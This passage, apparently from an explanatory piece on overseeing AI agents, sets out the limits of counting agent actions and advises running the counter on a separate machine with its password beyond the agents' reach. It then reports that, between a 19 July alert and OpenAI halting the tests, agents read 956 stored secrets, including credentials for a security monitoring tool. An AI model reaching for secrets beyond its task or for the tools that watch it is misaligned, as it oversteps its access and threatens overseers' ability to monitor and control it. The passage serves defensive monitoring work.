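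Staff can't tell from a count what the agents are planning, and they may miss a few that work slowly. They also have to measure the normal level before a crisis. A center should run its counter on a separate machine and keep the password somewhere the agents' network can't reach. In the hours between the alert of 19 July and OpenAI's decision to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to interfere with it.
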